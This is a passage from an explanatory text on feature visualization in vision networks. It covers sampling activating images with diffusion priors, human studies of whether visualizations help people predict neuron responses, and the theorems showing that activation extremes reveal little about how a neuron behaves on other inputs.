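$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much activation counts and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

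Among all distributions whose average activation is at least $m$, the formula describes the one that differs least from natural images, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_i q_i\log(q_i/p_i)$. At the minimum, no small change to the $q_i$ that meets the constraints can lower the divergence, so $\log(q_i/p_i)=\beta s_i+\text{constant}$. Taking exponentials gives the formula, and a higher $m$ requires a higher $\beta$.

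Suppose there are only three types of image. Ordinary scenes make up 90% of all images and don't excite the neuron. Cats make up 9% and give an activation of 2. Foxes make up 1% and give an activation of 3. The table shows how often sampling would draw each type:

| $\beta$ | Ordinary scene | Cat | Fox | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 1.09 |
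| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% | 2.23 |
| 4 | 0.05% | 14% | 86% | 2.86 |

At $\beta=2$, for example, the relative weights are $0.90$ for scenes, $0.09\,e^4\approx4.91$ for cats and $0.01\,e^6\approx4.03$ for foxes. A handful of samples would probably include both animals, but activation maximization would show only a fox, the rarest type. Collecting photographs above a cutoff gives results that depend heavily on the cutoff. The collection is 90% cats at a cutoff of 1.9 and contains no cats at 2.1.

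Both animals appear without any reward for difference, so this approach avoids the artifacts that such a reward causes. But the result depends on $p$. If the model of natural images gave foxes a probability of 0.01% instead of 1%, their share at $\beta=2$ would fall from 41% to about 0.7%, and a viewer would conclude that the neuron detects only cats. A type with a probability of zero would never appear, however strongly it excited the neuron.

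Nobody has a formula for the probability of a photograph, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. At each step the program predicts the finished image, measures the activation it would produce, and adjusts the image slightly to raise that activation. The program stops making these adjustments when the activation passes a preset limit, which prevents extreme images but means that it doesn't sample exactly from the formula.

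#### Tests on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on DINOv3, a large vision model. They mostly studied features from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, rather than neurons. For 100 features, they compared the method with MACO and DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model generate activating images. They tuned the methods to reach similar activations, between 15 and 17 on average. Their paper describes MACO as a search over pixels, which isn't how Fel and colleagues define it, so this may not be a fair test of MACO.

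Four people and two AI models rated from 1 to 4 how clearly sets of four pictures showed a shared concept. The published human averages are 2.92 for sampling, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO, but these match only three of the four people in the paper's detailed results. With all four included, the averages are 2.88, 1.79 and 2.02, so sampling still comes first. The people differed considerably on the size of its advantage, as one gave sampling 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02.

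The rating can penalize accurate variety. In a smaller test, an AI model rated sampled pictures of 100 neurons at 2.24 on average and those of 100 transcoder features at 2.90. Zhou and colleagues take the neurons' lower average as a sign that neurons mix several concepts. But if a neuron does respond to both cats and cars, an accurate set of four pictures should show both, and a rater looking for one shared concept will mark it down.

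For one feature, the images sampled at low activations showed green surfaces and white lines like those of a tennis court, often with no ball. At higher activations, a tennis ball appeared consistently and the surroundings varied more. Someone who searched only for the images that activate the feature most would label it a ball feature and miss its weaker response to courts.

The main comparison used very high activations. For another feature, unguided samples from the diffusion model had an average activation of about 0.001, and stronger guidance moved the samples further from these unguided ones. At an activation of about 16, the images still look natural, but they come from a tiny and unusual part of what the model would generate without guidance.

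Zhou and colleagues also replaced the diffusion model trained on ImageNet with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. An automatic score for image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and a second score hardly changed. Both scores were still better than MACO's, even though a model trained only on faces poorly represents what natural images contain. The scores measure how good a picture looks, and a prior can produce good-looking pictures of the wrong thing. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images can also miss patterns that look unnatural but matter to the network.

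## Do the pictures help people predict a neuron's responses?

If a picture shows what a neuron detects, someone who has seen it should be better at guessing how the neuron responds to new images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, turns this into a score called explanation utility:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{explanation})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation}).$$

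Much of the disagreement about the experiments below concerns the second term, which is how often people would have been right anyway.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran what they describe as the first such test on the inner layers of a network. They used InceptionV1 and measured a channel's response as its average activation over the whole image.

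In a typical trial, one side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate a channel very strongly, and the other side shows nine that activate it very weakly. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from those that activate the channel most and one from those that activate it least. The participant picks the one they expect to activate the channel strongly, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and learns the right answer. The reference images are either photographs or pictures synthesized with the standard method from *Feature Visualization*.

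Ten people who knew about convolutional networks took part in the first experiment. It covered 45 channels, five from each of the nine layers from mixed3a to mixed5b. The researchers drew 36 at random and chose the other nine because they looked easy to interpret. Participants were right in 82% of trials with synthesized references and in 92% with photographs. Without references, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance. Photographs also made them more confident, and their correct answers came 3.7 seconds faster on average.

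The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without such experience, and 80 channels from five layers. Experience made no significant difference. The number of reference images also varied, and some trials left out the weakly activating ones. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the basic test online with 260 people.

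| Test | Reference images | Synthesized | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 9 strong, 9 weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment | 9 strong, 9 weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment | 1 strong | 64% | 73% |
| Online repeat | 9 strong, 9 weak | 65% | 84% |

People predicted responses more accurately with photographs than with synthesized images in every comparison, by 9 to 19 percentage points. Accuracy with synthesized images also varies much more than the often-quoted 82% suggests. Part of this variation may come from the choice of channels, since the online repeat used only nine.

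In the first experiment, people did only slightly better on the nine hand-picked channels than on the random ones. This suggests that selecting the best ones explains little of why published visualizations look convincing.

A more serious objection is that the comparison favours photographs, because the images participants judge are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. That reply is reasonable if the goal is prediction, but a participant can predict correctly without knowing what causes the response.

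The synthesized images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues stopped the search early, when the activation matched that of photographs. These pictures had little contrast and showed hardly any meaningful features, so matching the activations didn't make them easier to compare with photographs.

### Did the diversity objective make the pictures less useful?

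Borowski and colleagues added a diversity objective whenever they showed more than one synthesized image. The 82% and 72% figures therefore come from diverse sets of images, while the 64% figure comes from single images made without that objective.

In the second experiment, going from one strongly activating image to the full set of 18 raised accuracy by 18 points for photographs but only 8 points for synthesized images. The diversity term may have filled some of the extra synthesized images with irrelevant content. Another possible explanation is that synthesized images are harder to learn from, regardless of how they are made.

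The researchers had expected synthesized images to work especially well in the early layers, where channels respond to simple patterns, but found no such advantage. They suggest that the diversity term and settings not tuned to each layer may have made these images worse. For one channel in mixed3a, the photographs clearly distinguished horizontal from vertical stripes, but the orientation of lines in the synthesized images looked random.

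The formula may explain why. Early layers contain channels for lines at different angles, so turning some stripes changes which channels respond, which changes the Gram matrix. The diversity term can then reward stripes at the wrong angle, as long as the loss of activation is small enough. But in this case people did almost as well with the confusing pictures as with photographs. Seven of ten answered correctly with the pictures, compared with eight of ten with photographs.

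None of the studies discussed here compared the accuracy of participants shown nine pictures made with the diversity term with that of participants shown nine pictures from separate searches. The studies therefore show how useful diverse sets were, but not whether the pictures would have been more useful without the term.

### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph is covered

Synthesized images should show what causes a channel's response better than photographs do, and Zimmermann and colleagues designed a test in which that advantage should matter. People who know what causes the response should be able to predict what happens to it when someone hides part of the image.

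The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies. In each, they covered a 90-by-90-pixel square, about 16% of the image, with a uniform colour. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. If a channel detects dogs' heads, for example, the right choice is the copy that still shows the head.

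The study covered 18 channels from nine layers and had 50 online participants in each of five groups. One group saw nine synthesized images, again made with a diversity objective. Another saw nine photographs, and a third saw five photographs and four synthesized images. A fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except for the patch that mattered most to the channel. The last group saw no reference images.

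The researchers also worked out how well someone would do by following a simple rule that ignores the channel:

| Basis for the choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthesized images | 67% |
| Photographs, mixed set or blurred photographs | 66–67% |
| No reference images | 60% |
| Rule: choose the copy that hides less of the main object | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose square hides less contrast | 63% |
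| Rule: choose the copy with the square further from the centre | below 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy that hides less of what people tend to look at | below 63% |

Synthesized images had a utility of about 7 points under the explanation-utility formula. Every other kind of reference image had about the same utility, so there was no sign that synthesized images helped people understand causes better. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, took the whole test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so inattention did not cause the low scores.

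The main-object rule may be stronger than the table suggests. Three of the researchers judged which object in each photograph was the main one, and the 63% is the average of their individual scores. A majority vote of the three raised the score to 70%, slightly above that of people who had seen visualizations. Pooling three opinions gives the rule an advantage over one person working alone, but the result still shows that someone can score well on this test using general knowledge of photographs, without knowing anything about the channel.

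Accuracy was near or slightly above chance for most channels, but a few were easy. One easy channel seemed to respond to yellow and black, which were visible in both the references and the photographs people had to judge. People also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. The 67% average therefore combines some channels that people understood fairly well with many that they didn't.

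The square may cover an eye and most of the surrounding face, so someone who knows that the channel responds only to eyes does no better on the test than someone who thinks it responds to faces. A test with smaller or better-shaped patches might reveal an advantage that this one missed.

### A comparison of nine networks

These results all came from InceptionV1. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same choice between two photographs to test whether larger or more accurate networks have neurons that are easier to understand. It covered nine networks, including InceptionV1, several versions of ResNet-50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt and two vision transformers, with 84 units drawn at random from each. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

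With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent ones did somewhat worse. Synthesized images helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers tried both. They didn't test synthesized images on the vision transformers because they found no method they could justify for generating the images.

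The exception was a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial examples, whose synthesized images were significantly more useful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the idea that such training leaves fewer noisy patterns for the search to exploit. Photographs were far more helpful even for this network.

In the study, diversity weights tuned for InceptionV1 didn't carry over to other networks, and the best weight could differ even between two units in the same layer. The researchers therefore searched for a weight for each unit separately. They started at 1, multiplied by ten until the activation fell too far, and then narrowed the range. They kept the largest weight they found at which the synthesized images still activated the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph.

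This treats different networks more evenly, but it also pushes the diversity term close to the limit. If synthesized images can reach ten times the activation of the best photograph, as they did in the InceptionV1 experiment, the rule lets the diversity term reduce that activation by nine-tenths. Cadena and colleagues allowed a reduction of only a tenth. The low scores for synthesized images may therefore come partly from a very high diversity weight, and a rule that allowed a smaller reduction might have given clearer pictures.

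Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task a little harder for two of the networks, ResNet-50 and a version trained on images with captions. They asked about photographs near the 99th percentile of activation instead of the extremes. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthesized images. The references hadn't changed, so what people had learned from them about the unit's most extreme responses hardly helped them predict responses that were merely strong.

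The researchers estimated that testing people on the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar images look. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program's scores correlate with people's results, and that the differences it finds between networks come mainly from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret. An automated score makes it possible to test whole networks, but its agreement with people's answers is only as informative as the task they were given.

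### Getting the answer by elimination

A flaw in the task is that participants can choose the right photograph without knowing what the channel detects. If the weakly activating references include corn and one of the two new photographs shows corn, the other must be the right answer. Some participants in the first study had already noticed this, and told Borowski and colleagues that the choice was trivial once they recognized the weakly activating photograph.

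To measure how much this helps, Colin and colleagues reran trials from the nine-network study for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th of 50,000. These photographs carry almost no information about what excites the unit, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials), both significantly above chance.

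With proper references, people had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves a gain of 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses.

That conclusion depends on subtraction being the right correction. Suppose instead that elimination settles a share $e$ of the trials and that people guess in the rest. Their accuracy with uninformative references is then

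$$e+\frac{1-e}{2},$$

so $e$ is 20% for ResNet-50 and about 7% for ViT-B/32. If people also got those trials right when they had proper references, they must have answered about 79% of the remaining trials correctly for ResNet-50 and 78% for ViT-B/32. On this calculation the two networks are practically tied. The control experiment therefore undermines the original ranking without establishing the opposite one.

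Several of the earlier findings need a second look in this light:

- **The 82% for synthesized images.** Nobody has measured the elimination baseline for InceptionV1 with synthesized references. If it were also 60%, the strongly activating pictures would be worth 22 points instead of 32.
- **The advantage of photographs.** Part of the gap between 82% and 92% could come from elimination, because a weakly activating photograph is easier to match with another photograph than a weakly activating synthetic image is. But photographs also won, by 73% to 64%, when participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. That contrast survives.
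- **The test with covered squares.** It had no weakly activating references, and both choices were copies of the same photograph. It also included a group that saw no references, so the estimate of about 7 points stands.
- **The near-chance result in the harder task.** Elimination can only have raised people's scores there, so the finding that synthesized images gave almost no help also stands. The drop from the easier task is harder to interpret, because less extreme photographs make elimination harder too.
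- **The comparison of nine networks.** Small differences between them mean little while the baselines of the other seven are unknown.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that people can't solve by elimination. They studied features that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision transformers. Two had been trained on labelled photographs. The other four (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3) are foundation models, which are trained on captioned or unlabelled images and serve as a starting point for many applications. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

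For each feature, participants saw one synthesized picture made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heat maps marking where it responds in those photographs. In the first task, they clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the second, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

The score for a click comes from a heat map of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of the map's pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $m$ the share with a value below the map's average. The score is

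$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{m} & \text{if } p<m,\\[2mm] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-m}{1-m} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If 70% of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel ranked above 91% of the others scores 0.85. A click on an average pixel scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call chance level, but random clicks actually average $0.75-m/2$, where $m$ is the fraction of pixels below average. In this example, that is 0.40. Features with a small, concentrated response have a higher $m$, so random clicks score lower on them. These features still tended to be easier to find, as the networks with more concentrated responses had higher scores among the six tested.

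To score the descriptions, a program used CLIP to measure how well each one matched crops of the nine photographs (plausibility), with 0.19 as the chance level. Another program measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were (agreement). The table gives the median scores for each network, with click scores out of 100, and the average confidence:

| Network | Click | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
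|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labelled photographs) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (labelled photographs) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the labelled-photograph network of the same size, in both tasks. As in the nine-network study, networks that were better at their job weren't easier to understand. The click scores depend on the heat maps, which are estimates. When the researchers scored the same clicks with a different heat-map method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from about 6 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below DINOv3 and CLIP.

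The descriptions have a similar limitation. A plausible description fits the photographs that excite the feature, but CLIP can't show whether the network responds to the thing described or to something that appears alongside it. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their score is a substitute for a direct test.

#### Confidence and accuracy

People can be confident that they understand a network's features and still describe them poorly. They were more confident about DINOv2's features than about those of any other network, yet DINOv2 came last for clicks and agreement and second to last for plausibility. Across the six networks, confidence was only weakly related to the quality of the descriptions, with rank correlations of 0.34 for plausibility and 0.30 for agreement, though six networks are too few to estimate this relationship precisely.

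People can also underestimate how much the pictures help them. Borowski and colleagues asked participants how intuitive they found the synthesized images for three channels, on a scale from −100 to 100. The ratings varied widely and averaged near zero, although the same people later answered well above chance. Some participants said their gut feeling was more reliable than careful thought. Participants in the online repeat seemed more confident with synthesized images than the laboratory participants had been, but answered less accurately.

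#### What the synthesized picture contributed

The experiments by Colin and colleagues don't show how useful synthesized pictures are by themselves, because everyone saw them together with photographs and heat maps. A participant could have ignored the synthesized picture and clicked on whatever the heat maps had marked in the nine photographs. The experiments also used only one synthesized picture per feature, so they didn't test diverse sets.

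The closest evidence comes from the test with covered squares, in which people who saw synthesized images alongside photographs were about as accurate as people who saw only photographs. But the synthesized images replaced four of the nine photographs instead of being added to them, so they may have made up for the loss of those photographs.

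## Do the pictures describe how the network treats real photographs?

A synthesized picture and a photograph can excite the same neuron equally strongly for different reasons. An output neuron for "cat" might respond to a photograph because earlier neurons have detected ears, paws and fur, and to a synthesized picture because thousands of small patterns, none of them catlike, together excite it just as much. Such a picture would be a poor guide to what excites the neuron in real photographs.

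Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether this happens in one trained network, InceptionV1. They also proved that the inputs that excite a neuron most and least reveal very little about how it responds to anything else. The proofs cover every function that a neuron might compute, so they support a different conclusion from the test.

### Comparing pictures with photographs layer by layer

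The test uses output neurons because each one stands for a single ImageNet category, so it is clear what should activate it. Photographs of cats share features, so they should activate some of the same neurons in the layers before the output. A good picture for the "cat" neuron should activate many of those neurons too.

To compare two images, the program lists all the activations in a layer for each image and computes Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces every activation by its rank within its own list and measures how well the ranks agree. For $n$ activations without ties,

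$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of activation $i$. For example, take a layer with four neurons, and let one photograph produce activations of 9, 5, 2 and 0 and another 30, 4, 3 and 1. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1. A picture that produces 1, 8, 0 and 5 has a correlation of 0 with both. Since only the order counts, a picture doesn't score badly merely because it activates everything more strongly than a photograph does.

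Geirhos and colleagues made three comparisons in each layer: photographs with others of the same category ($s_{\text{same}}$), photographs with those of other categories ($s_{\text{other}}$), and pictures with photographs of the category they were meant to show ($s_{\text{pic}}$). They then put the last result on a scale set by the first two:

$$\frac{s_{\text{pic}}-s_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{other}}}.$$

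A score of 1 means the pictures resemble photographs of their category as much as those photographs resemble one another. At 0, a "cat" picture resembles photographs of cats no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

They estimated that a full comparison of ImageNet's validation photographs across the network's 138 layers and sub-layers would take about 1,800 years, so they drew ten categories at random, made ten pictures for each with the standard method from *Feature Visualization*, and compared a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

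The pictures' scores stayed close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other measures, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, gave the same result. The rise is expected because the search adjusts the picture until the output neuron responds strongly. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers can come from different activations in earlier layers. They accept that a picture may differ from photographs in fine detail, but argue that it should resemble them in the middle and later layers, where neurons respond to parts of objects.

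### How much a low score means

They conclude from this that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". That conclusion is broad for a test of ten categories in one network, and a picture could score lower for several reasons other than having the wrong features.

The scale can exaggerate small differences. In some layers, photographs of cats may be hardly more similar to one another than to photographs of pizzas. The researchers dropped a layer only if the average similarity within categories and the average between categories differed by less than 0.01. If those averages were 0.31 and 0.30, a picture with a similarity of 0.305 would score 0.5 and one with 0.295 would score −0.5. A low score is more informative in layers where photographs of the same category clearly resemble one another.

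The correlation also depends on where features appear, because it compares the images position by position. The largest layer contributes 802,816 numbers per image, one for each channel at each position. If a fur channel responds only at the first of four positions in one image and only at the last in the other, the correlation is −1/3, although both images contain the same amount of fur. Photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, whereas synthesized pictures often repeat it all over the image, so some of the dissimilarity may come from where the features are. Averaging each channel over its positions before comparing could test this.

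The background raises a similar problem. Photographs of aeroplanes resemble one another partly because many of them contain blue sky, so a picture that showed an aeroplane and correctly left out the sky would lose that part of the similarity. Geirhos and colleagues describe the opposite error: if a neuron detects grass, and all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test and still mislead the viewer. They regard passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. The aeroplane example suggests that even calling it necessary is too strict, at least for small losses of similarity.

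A reviewer asked whether the pictures fail only because they are unlike anything in the training data. In response, the researchers computed the two averages for photographs from two other collections, ImageNet-V2 and NINCO. ImageNet-V2 has the same categories as ImageNet, but standard networks are about 10 to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's categories. In both collections, photographs of the same kind of object were still more similar to each other than the pictures were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

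The network evidently gives similar activations to two photographs of the same unfamiliar object. But these comparisons use only photographs, so they don't show how a faithful image of another kind would score. A painting of a cat might also score badly in the early and middle layers, though few people would call it misleading. Paintings or sketches of the ten categories would have been a more useful control.

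Even with these reservations, layout and background alone are unlikely to explain a score near 0 across most of a network. The pictures probably excite the output neuron through unusual combinations of activations. It is unknown how far this applies to the hidden channels that most published pictures depict. A hidden channel has no category, but one could compare its pictures with the photographs that excite it most. A hidden channel also has fewer layers before it in which the pictures' activations could differ from those of photographs.

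### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the test with Pearson correlation on 50 categories, again in InceptionV1. Ordinary pictures still did poorly, so the result doesn't depend on the original ten categories.

The paper's own method did much better. It starts the search from a photograph $x_0$ and maximizes

$$a(x)-\mu\,\|h(x)-h(x_0)\|,$$

where $a$ is the activation of the output neuron, $h$ lists the activations in an early layer and $\mu$ sets how strongly the search has to stay near the photograph. At each step, the program applies the same random crop and noise to both images. The researchers made a picture from each of 1,751 correctly classified photographs, taking 100 steps for each, and compared it with the other photographs of its category. At a moderate $\mu$, the pictures resembled those photographs even more closely than the photographs resembled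 one another. The paper calls such images "supernatural".

A simple model can explain this. Suppose each photograph's activations are the sum of a part common to the category and an individual part with the same variance. Two photographs then correlate at 0.5, while an image that contains only the common part correlates with each photograph at $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. A search that strengthens what a category has in common should move an image toward that common part.

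The penalty holds the activations in mixed3a close to those of a real photograph, so a good score in the early layers is almost guaranteed. The scores in later layers are better evidence that the method works, because the penalty doesn't act on those layers directly. With a very strong penalty, the later scores got worse, although the early scores were excellent. With no penalty, the pictures drifted towards ordinary visualizations, so starting from a photograph isn't enough to keep the search near photographs.

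A picture of this kind can still mislead. One photograph of an iguana strongly inhibited the "school bus" neuron. When the researchers altered it to excite that neuron, the iguana changed considerably, so a viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the original. To prevent this, *Feature Accentuation* adds a mask that shows only the areas that mattered to the neuron in the original photograph.

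For ResNet-50, *VITAL* compares images only in the second-to-last layer. It maps that layer's activations for five dog breeds in two dimensions. Photographs form five clusters, while the ordinary pictures for all five breeds fall on a single spot away from the clusters. Distances on such maps are unreliable, but if the ordinary pictures are that far from photographs, the difference persists almost to the output in this network. Pictures made with DeepInversion land in the right clusters even though people can hardly recognize a dog in them, so a picture can resemble photographs inside the network without resembling them to a human viewer.

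### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Geirhos and colleagues argue that no method based on maximizing an activation can guarantee that its pictures describe how the network treats real photographs, even if the search works perfectly. Researchers have also deliberately changed the pictures while keeping the network's behaviour on photographs practically the same, which shows that the pictures can fail to describe that behaviour.

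The theory treats a neuron as a function $f$. Its input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, such as pixel values, and its output is also between 0 and 1. The user of feature visualization receives four things:

$$\Phi(f)=(x_{\min},\,x_{\max},\,f_{\min},\,f_{\max}).$$

These are the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, along with those two activation values. People have less information in practice, because a real search may stop at a lower peak.

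From these four things the user has to predict $f(x)$ for a new input. Let $\hat f$ be the prediction, worked out from $\Phi(f)$ by any rule whatever. One rule always works to some extent, which is to answer with the midpoint $m=(f_{\min}+f_{\max})/2$ every time. Since $f(x)$ can't lie outside the range,

$$|f(x)-m|\le\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

This answer makes no use of what the pictures show. The first main theorem says that no other rule can promise a smaller error. For every rule and every function $f$ in several broad classes, there is another function $f'$ in the same class with $\Phi(f')=\Phi(f)$ and

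$$\max_x|f'(x)-\hat f(x)|\ge\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The second theorem concerns an easier task than predicting the exact value of $f(x)$, which is deciding whether it is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Unless $f$ is constant, there is again an $f'$ with the same extremes for which the rule gives the wrong answer at some input.

The proof needs only two functions. With a single input, a minimum of 0 at $x=0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x=1$, they are

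$$f_1(x)=\max(0,\,2x-1),\qquad f_2(x)=\min(1,\,2x).$$

The first stays at 0 until the halfway point and then climbs, while the second climbs first and then stays at 1. Someone who knows only the extremes has to make the same prediction for both. At $x=0.5$ the true values are 0 and 1, and no single number is within less than 0.5 of both. (The flat parts contain many tied extremes, but tilting them very slightly makes the extremes unique and barely changes the numbers.)

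As stated, the theorems guarantee a bad prediction at only one input, which might never occur. But steeper versions of the same pair, $\max(0,100x-99)$ and $\min(1,100x)$, have the same extremes and differ by the whole range for 98% of the inputs.

### What a user would have to know about the neuron

If the extremes say so little, perhaps knowing what kind of function $f$ is would make up for it. Geirhos and colleagues worked through a series of such assumptions:

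| What the user knows about $f$ | Can they predict $f(x)$, even approximately? | Can they tell which extreme $f(x)$ is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network that fits some set of data as well as possible | No | No |
| It changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, with $L$ known | No | Only if $L$ is small |
| It consists of straight or flat pieces | No | No |
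| It never falls as the inputs rise, or never rises | No | No |
| It is convex (it never lies above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that the user's predictions aren't guaranteed to be correct, though some may be. Apart from a few special cases, for every function in the class there is another function with the same extremes that the user would predict incorrectly.

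Some assumptions help a little but don't change the answer. Assuming the function is convex, for example, lowers the error that the proof shows is unavoidable from half of the range to a quarter.

The limit on steepness has a threshold. With one input again, and extremes of 0 and 1 at the two ends, $L$ must be at least 1. At $L=1$ the function must be a straight line, so the user knows it completely. At $L=1.5$ they can predict every value to within 0.25. At $L=2$ the functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both possible, so the user can do no better than answer with the midpoint.

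Image classifiers are probably far above this threshold. If changing every pixel by at most 4/255 of its range can move an output by half its range, $L$ is at least 32. Training a network to withstand adversarial examples is associated with a smaller $L$, which fits the earlier finding that the synthesized pictures were more useful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. But a network that resists changes of 4/255 could have an $L$ far above 2, so the theory guarantees nothing for it either.

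### Two detectors with the same best picture

The row for affine functions with several inputs is the most surprising, because nothing could be much simpler than a weighted sum. To see why the extremes don't settle even this case, let $a$ be the amount of fur in an image and $b$ the amount of grass, both between 0 and 1, and consider two neurons:

$$f=0.9a+0.1b,\qquad g=0.1a+0.9b.$$

| Image | $a$, $b$ | $f$ | $g$ |
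|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fur nor grass | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur only | 1, 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Grass only | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first neuron detects fur and the second detects grass. Yet both respond most to an image full of fur and grass and least to an image with neither, and their highest and lowest activations are the same. Feature visualization in the theorem's sense therefore gives identical results for them. Someone who sees only those results has to guess how strongly a given neuron responds to an image of a fur coat on a hanger, at (1, 0). A guess of 0.5 is off by 0.4 for either neuron. Over the whole square of possible images, one neuron's activation is above 0.5 and the other's is below it in about 44% of cases.

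This example also corrects a slip in the published proof. For affine functions with two inputs, Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the failure with the minimum at one of the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0) and the maximum at the other. They treat a minimum at (0, 0) as a case in which the user can recover the function exactly. The value at (0, 0) does fix the constant, but when the maximum is at (1, 1) the two weights can still be swapped, as they are in $f$ and $g$. Their negative result therefore applies more widely than their proof shows.

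Fixing the overall intensity of the image, as Erhan and colleagues did, also avoids the problem in this example. The theorem lets each input vary independently between 0 and 1, so the search sets both fur and grass to their maximum. With $a^2+b^2=1$ instead, the best image for $f$ is about (0.99, 0.11), which is nearly all fur, and the best image for $g$ is nearly all grass. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such a constraint could make affine functions predictable.

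So the constraints that practitioners add to get clearer pictures may also make the pictures more informative, but not reliably. Zhou and colleagues warn that hand-designed constraints may introduce their own biases, and for functions that aren't affine, the constrained maximum is still only one point.

### Are trained networks as bad as the worst case?

The theorems prove that every function has a misleading partner, but not that training would ever produce it. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple, which is true, since a network with a single hidden neuron can compute $f_1$ or $f_2$. They also point out that there are whole families of such functions, not just a few contrived ones. But they leave open how often training on realistic data produces them, because answering that would require a much better understanding of which functions networks learn.

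The table's row for networks that fit their data well doesn't settle this question. A network belongs to that class if it is the best possible fit to some distribution of data, so the proof can use any distribution. The one it uses has inputs spread evenly over all possible values, with labels drawn at random according to the function the network is meant to learn. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and the theorem doesn't show that training on them produces both members of a misleading pair.

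A more general objection is that the same form of argument would also rule out trusting a classifier on new photographs. For any finite set of photographs that a classifier gets right, another function agrees with it on all of them and fails on the next one. People still expect a good classifier to do well on new photographs from the same source, and it usually does. They rely on regularities that a worst-case argument leaves out, and a claim about a neuron can rely on similar regularities if someone has tested the claim.

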